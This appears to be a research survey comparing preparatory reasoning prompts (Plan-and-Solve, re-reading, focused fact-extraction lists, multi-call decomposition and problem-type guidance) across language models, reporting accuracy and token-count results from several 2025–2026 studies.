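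Even ordinary models often restate a problem or start solving it when a prompt asks only for the answer. Ariel and colleagues used a language model to check 2,525 replies to such prompts. Among replies longer than 16 tokens, it found a step towards the answer in 63% on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult logic and language tasks. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max gave long replies to 76% of the GSM8K questions, and all 80 of its long replies in the sample contained a reasoning step.

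In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label 28 elements, such as setting goals or checking a step, in about 192,000 written chains of reasoning. They also gave 30 problems to 15 reasoning models and to people who thought aloud. The table shows average scores on those 30 problems, adjusted for length, where 0 means an element was absent and 2 means it was clearly present.

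| Element | People | Models | Models, when right | Models, when wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Splitting the problem and combining the results | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Setting and adjusting goals | 0.79 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Picking out relevant details | 0.97 | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Reframing the problem | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The models split problems and set goals without being told to, and did so more visibly than people, who tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid. The models reframed problems much less often. All four elements were more common in correct solutions, but this may be partly because easy problems make both the elements and correct answers more likely, as with the neat plans in Plan-and-Solve.

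A preparatory prompt has more room to change the order of the elements. In the large collection, models most often started by reasoning forward from the facts, in 36% of the chains on problems with a set procedure and 45% of those on problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. But the sequence most strongly associated with success started by picking out the relevant details. If the order causes the success, a prompt that makes a model examine the problem first might help.

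### Planning and re-reading on ordinary models

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* compares PS+ and re-reading with chain-of-thought on six models without special reasoning training, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3-30B. The table gives their average accuracy in percent. StrategyQA questions combine several everyday facts, and T4D questions are about what to do in a situation that depends on what a character knows.

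| Test | Chain-of-thought | PS+ | Re-reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 84.0 | 85.7 | 83.9 |
| AQuA | 63.6 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| MATH-500 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| StrategyQA | 71.3 | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| T4D | 54.7 | 53.4 | 55.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 60.5 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| Average | 66.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 |

PS+ beat chain-of-thought in 19 of the 36 pairings of model and test, about what chance would produce. Re-reading beat chain-of-thought in 26, though by small margins. It also took less time than chain-of-thought on five of the six models. Qwen3-30B took 425 seconds per task with re-reading, 469 with chain-of-thought and 536 with PS+.

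On hard mathematics, reasoning training helped much more than either prompt. Phi-4 scored 74.6% on MATH-500 with chain-of-thought, 76.4% with PS+ and 74.8% with re-reading. Its reasoning version scored 91.2%.

In the paper's own method, ATAR, the model writes one step of a plan, carries it out and then writes the next. The software also steers the model by strengthening the influence of the original question and the current plan step on what it writes. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini both scored higher with ATAR than with chain-of-thought on all six tests. Without the steering, alternating between planning and solving still helped Llama on all six but lowered Phi-4-mini's score on five.

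Llama scored 40.9% on AQuA when only the plan step was strengthened, compared with 50.8% with chain-of-thought and 55.5% with the full method. A plan seems to help most when the model keeps using the question too, which fits the losses Bu and colleagues saw when later calls couldn't see the original problem. The researchers also sorted 300 of ATAR's failures and attributed 6.5% to bad plans and 30% to misunderstanding the problem, so better planning alone would have fixed few of them.

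### Plan-and-Solve and fact extraction on reasoning models

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, tested preparatory prompts on four Qwen3 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In their own method, F-CoT, one call extracts the relevant facts and the question into a numbered list, without calculating anything. A second call solves the problem from the list alone. For the jam problem, the list might be:

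> Info 1: Mara made 40 jars.
>
> Info 2: 8 of these jars broke on the way to the market.
>
> Info 3: At the market, she sold three quarters of the remaining jars.
>
> Info 4: She charged 4 euros for each jar.
>
> Question: How much money did she take?

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. Each cell gives Pass@5 in percent, then the average number of tokens. Pass@5 counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right, so it can hide differences in how reliable a single attempt is. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with large, unusual ones.

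| Prompt | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain-of-thought | 97.0 / 1,487 | 71.9 / 4,429 | 99.4 / 4,931 |
| Plan-and-Solve (PS+ wording) | 97.0 / 1,457 | 72.9 / 4,285 | 99.4 / 4,697 |
| CoRe | 96.7 / 1,481 | 73.3 / 4,253 | 98.8 / 4,692 |
| F-CoT, list by GPT-5 mini | 95.7 / 476 | 77.0 / 1,838 | 98.6 / 2,437 |
| F-CoT, model's own list | 94.0 / 581 | 70.5 / 1,963 | 98.0 / 2,526 |

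Across all four models on these three sets, Plan-and-Solve and CoRe each changed Pass@5 by less than 2 points and the token count by less than 10%. We'd expect changes this small if the models already plan and list conditions by themselves. But the three larger models had almost no room to improve their Pass@5 on SVAMP or MATH-500, so GSM-Hard is the more informative test. Each prompt raised their scores there by between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

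One of the paper's examples suggests that F-CoT's gain of 5 points on GSM-Hard may come from keeping models from correcting implausible numbers, rather than from better understanding. In the example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4,933,828 and sells the rest at $2 each. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-14B flagged a possible typo, changed the number and answered $16.13. With F-CoT's list, it also flagged a possible error but followed the instruction to use only the given facts and answered −$9,867,630, which is the benchmark's reference answer.

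Struppek and colleagues found that negative answers like this account for most of the difference on GSM-Hard. They acknowledge that an ordinary prompt with an instruction to take the numbers as given could probably do as well. Questioning the number of eggs arguably shows a better understanding of the problem, even though the answer is marked wrong.

The method did worse on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problem statements are already concise. With lists from GPT-5 mini, Pass@5 fell in seven of eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The losses total only 12 problems in 240, but their consistency is a reason not to compress a statement that is already short.

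### Fewer tokens

F-CoT's clearer benefit is shorter reasoning. With lists from GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-14B used about a third as many tokens on SVAMP and half as many on MATH-500. Those counts exclude the tokens GPT-5 mini used to write the lists, but the lists themselves were short, averaging 126 tokens on MATH-500. When the model wrote its own lists, the totals included them and were only slightly higher.

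Only part of the token saving came from the list. The F-CoT prompt also told the model to use only the given facts and to cite them by number. When Struppek and colleagues gave the model nearly identical short instructions with either the original problem or the list, it used 4,246 tokens with the problem and 3,184 with the list. This 25% saving is about half of the saving in the main results.

The layout mattered less than the selection of facts. Running the same facts together as plain text took 2,707 tokens, compared with 2,437 for the standard list. GPT-5 mini classified the sentences in the model's reasoning. The list more than halved the number of sentences that worked towards a solution and reduced filler such as "Wait, let me re-read the problem." The number of sentences that repeated facts from the problem stayed about the same, partly because the prompt told the model to cite them.

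Solving from the list alone caused a few errors, such as answering 0.05 instead of 5% when the list left out an instruction to answer as a percentage. When the model received both the list and the original, its Pass@5 was 99.2% and it used 2,898 tokens, still 41% fewer than with ordinary chain-of-thought.

Small models were poor at writing their own lists. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B fell from 98.8% to 93.8%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 90.2% to 24.4%. The smallest model scored 87.2% with lists from GPT-5 mini, so most of its drop came from writing poor lists. A larger model can write the lists for a smaller one, but the user then has to run two models.

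#### When several calls are worth paying for

Splitting a task into separate calls usually costs more. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model. Chain-of-thought and Plan-and-Solve each used one call. ReAct alternated between reasoning and acting, while plan-and-execute wrote a plan and carried out its steps in separate calls. A further version ran independent steps in parallel.

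The table gives accuracy in percent. HumanEval tests programming, and the writing task is to work the answers to five trivia questions into a story.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | HotpotQA | Trivia writing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain-of-thought | 93.5 | 50.1 | 86.2 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 92.1 | 49.4 | 84.5 | 62.1 | 48.8 |
| ReAct | 91.6 | 44.7 | 89.9 | 53.3 | 61.5 |
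| Plan-and-execute | 92.5 | 52.1 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-execute, parallel | 90.8 | 48.0 | 84.3 | 65.2 | 64.3 |

Plan-and-Solve scored below chain-of-thought on every test. The multi-call methods gained 12 to 15 points on trivia writing, where the model has to find five answers and then fit them into one story. On GSM8K, they all scored lower than a single chain-of-thought call.

Plan-and-execute used more than ten times as many tokens on the writing task as the single-call method that used the most. The parallel version used about four times as many tokens as single-call methods. The extra tokens might be acceptable for a gain of 13 points on the writing task, but not for a gain of 2 points on MATH or a loss on GSM8K.

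Liu and colleagues therefore had the model choose a method for each problem. They used a second prompt to rate the model's confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. If the rating was below 0.7, the system switched to another method, up to three times. About 85% of the final answers came from single-call methods.

| Version, on HumanEval | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 88.6 | 846 |
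| Random first choice | 87.2 | 2,782 |
| Direct answer first | 86.6 | 542 |
| No confidence check | 86.0 | 753 |

Choosing a method used 70% fewer tokens than starting at random. Starting with a direct answer used even fewer tokens but scored 2 points lower. As with the learned rule for choosing a rewrite, much of the benefit came from avoiding extra work on problems that didn't need it.

The researchers also varied which model wrote the plan and which carried it out, using Qwen2.5 models on MATH. Using a larger model to carry out the plan raised accuracy more than using one to write it. Reasoning versions carried out plans better than ordinary versions at every size. However, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote more plans in an invalid format than its ordinary counterpart, so a stronger reasoner isn't necessarily the better choice for writing a plan that software has to read.

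### Guidance suited to the type of problem

Plan-and-Solve gives the same instruction for every problem. Li and colleagues used different instructions for each type of problem, based on the sequences of elements they had found in successful reasoning. For dilemmas, the sequence was to identify the values in conflict, list possible resolutions, and work out what would follow from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each sequence into instructions, which went before the problem.

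They tested 15 open-weight reasoning models on 11 types of problems, with 50 problems of each type. Half were problems the model had originally solved, and half were ones it had failed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three groups of five models, ranked by ordinary accuracy.

| Type of problem | Weakest five | Middle five | Strongest five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Following a set procedure | −3.6 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
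| Word problems | −1.2 | +9.2 | +7.2 |
| Logic puzzles | −7.2 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Making a decision | −10.8 | −3.6 | −0.8 |
| Design | −6.4 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Case analysis | +5.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 |
| Dilemmas | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 |
| All 11 types | −3.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

The guidance helped the strongest group most, raising its accuracy from 59.0% to 64.3%. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 9.5 and 13.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, so weak models lose more from the disruption than they gain. Model size can't explain why accuracy on logic puzzles fell in all three groups.

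The large gain on dilemmas is hard to interpret. These problems have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude had also written the guidance, so the guidance may have made responses more like Claude's without making them better. This objection applies less to word problems because most have checkable answers.

On those, the results differ from Struppek and colleagues' Plan-and-Solve results. Qwen3-32B gained 14 points on word problems from the guidance, but less than 1 point from Plan-and-Solve on any of their test sets. This could be because a stronger model wrote the guidance, which was tailored to the type of problem, and because the test deliberately included many problems that the model had failed. Even so, Qwen3-14B gained nothing on word problems. With only 50 problems per type, each problem counts for 2 points, so the results for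 single models are rough.

Li and colleagues compared the guidance with no guidance. A general instruction of similar length, or the guidance for a different type of problem, would have been a better control. Without one, we can't tell whether matching the structure to the problem matters or whether any detailed advice would have helped.

### A record that a person can check

A preparatory step can be useful even if it doesn't change the score, because it can show how the model read the problem. The full chain-of-thought contains this too, but it may run to thousands of tokens and can look convincing when it is wrong. In the study by Li and colleagues, people's reasoning scored 1.81 out of 2 for logical coherence when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For models, the difference was only 0.18, so a reader who looks for contradictions will miss many of the models' failures.

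Checking its steps was a better sign that a model had solved the problem correctly. Verification scored 0.79 in correct model solutions and 0.21 in wrong ones. But a model can check every calculation and still misread the question, so a reader also needs to compare its interpretation with the original problem.

A short list makes that comparison easier. If the list for the jam problem included "8 jars broke" but omitted "on the way to the market", a reader could notice the missing words and add them before the model starts solving. Struppek and colleagues see this as an advantage of their structured format. They also have the model cite the numbered facts as it uses them, which helps a reader trace a mistake to its source.

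The list is a more dependable record when the solver doesn't see the original problem, because the list is then its only source of information about the problem. A solver that has both texts may rely on an interpretation that the list doesn't show. Even a correct restatement may not reflect what the solver used. In the plumber example from Problem Elaboration Prompting, the model copied the rule about part-hours correctly but then didn't apply it.

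These are reasons to expect a benefit, but Struppek and colleagues didn't test whether people catch more misreadings with a list than without one. They measured accuracy and token counts.

### Advice and evidence for the newest models

Developers' advice has moved away from elaborate reasoning instructions. OpenAI's guide for o1 already recommended leaving out the instruction to think step by step. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) interprets OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5 as favouring short, direct, task-focused instructions. It also quotes OpenAI's description of a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly based on whether the user asks it to think hard. A few words can therefore still change how much the system reasons, even if a detailed plan is unnecessary. Users can also correct a badly stated problem while keeping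 their instructions short.

Reasoning instructions can still have large effects on some recent models. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. GPT-4o and Gemini also lost accuracy at the harder levels.

At the hardest level, the output format caused part of the problem. The models had to answer in JSON, a strict format that software can read, within a token limit. With the reasoning prompt, 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's rate fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. The extra reasoning seems to have used up tokens the answer needed. A preparatory prompt that makes a model write more carries the same risk when output length is limited.

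Measuring the benefit is also getting harder. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers, so researchers can only ask for a direct answer or force one. On three benchmarks, switching between these two baselines changed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in 18% to 21% of model pairs. A claim that a prompt helps weak models more than strong ones, or the reverse, may therefore depend on how the researchers obtained the direct answers.

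None of these studies tested Plan-and-Solve, re-reading or fact extraction on a leading model of late 2026. The closest test, on Qwen4-Max, covered only chain-of-thought, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. A direct test is needed to show whether the Qwen3 results hold for the newest models.
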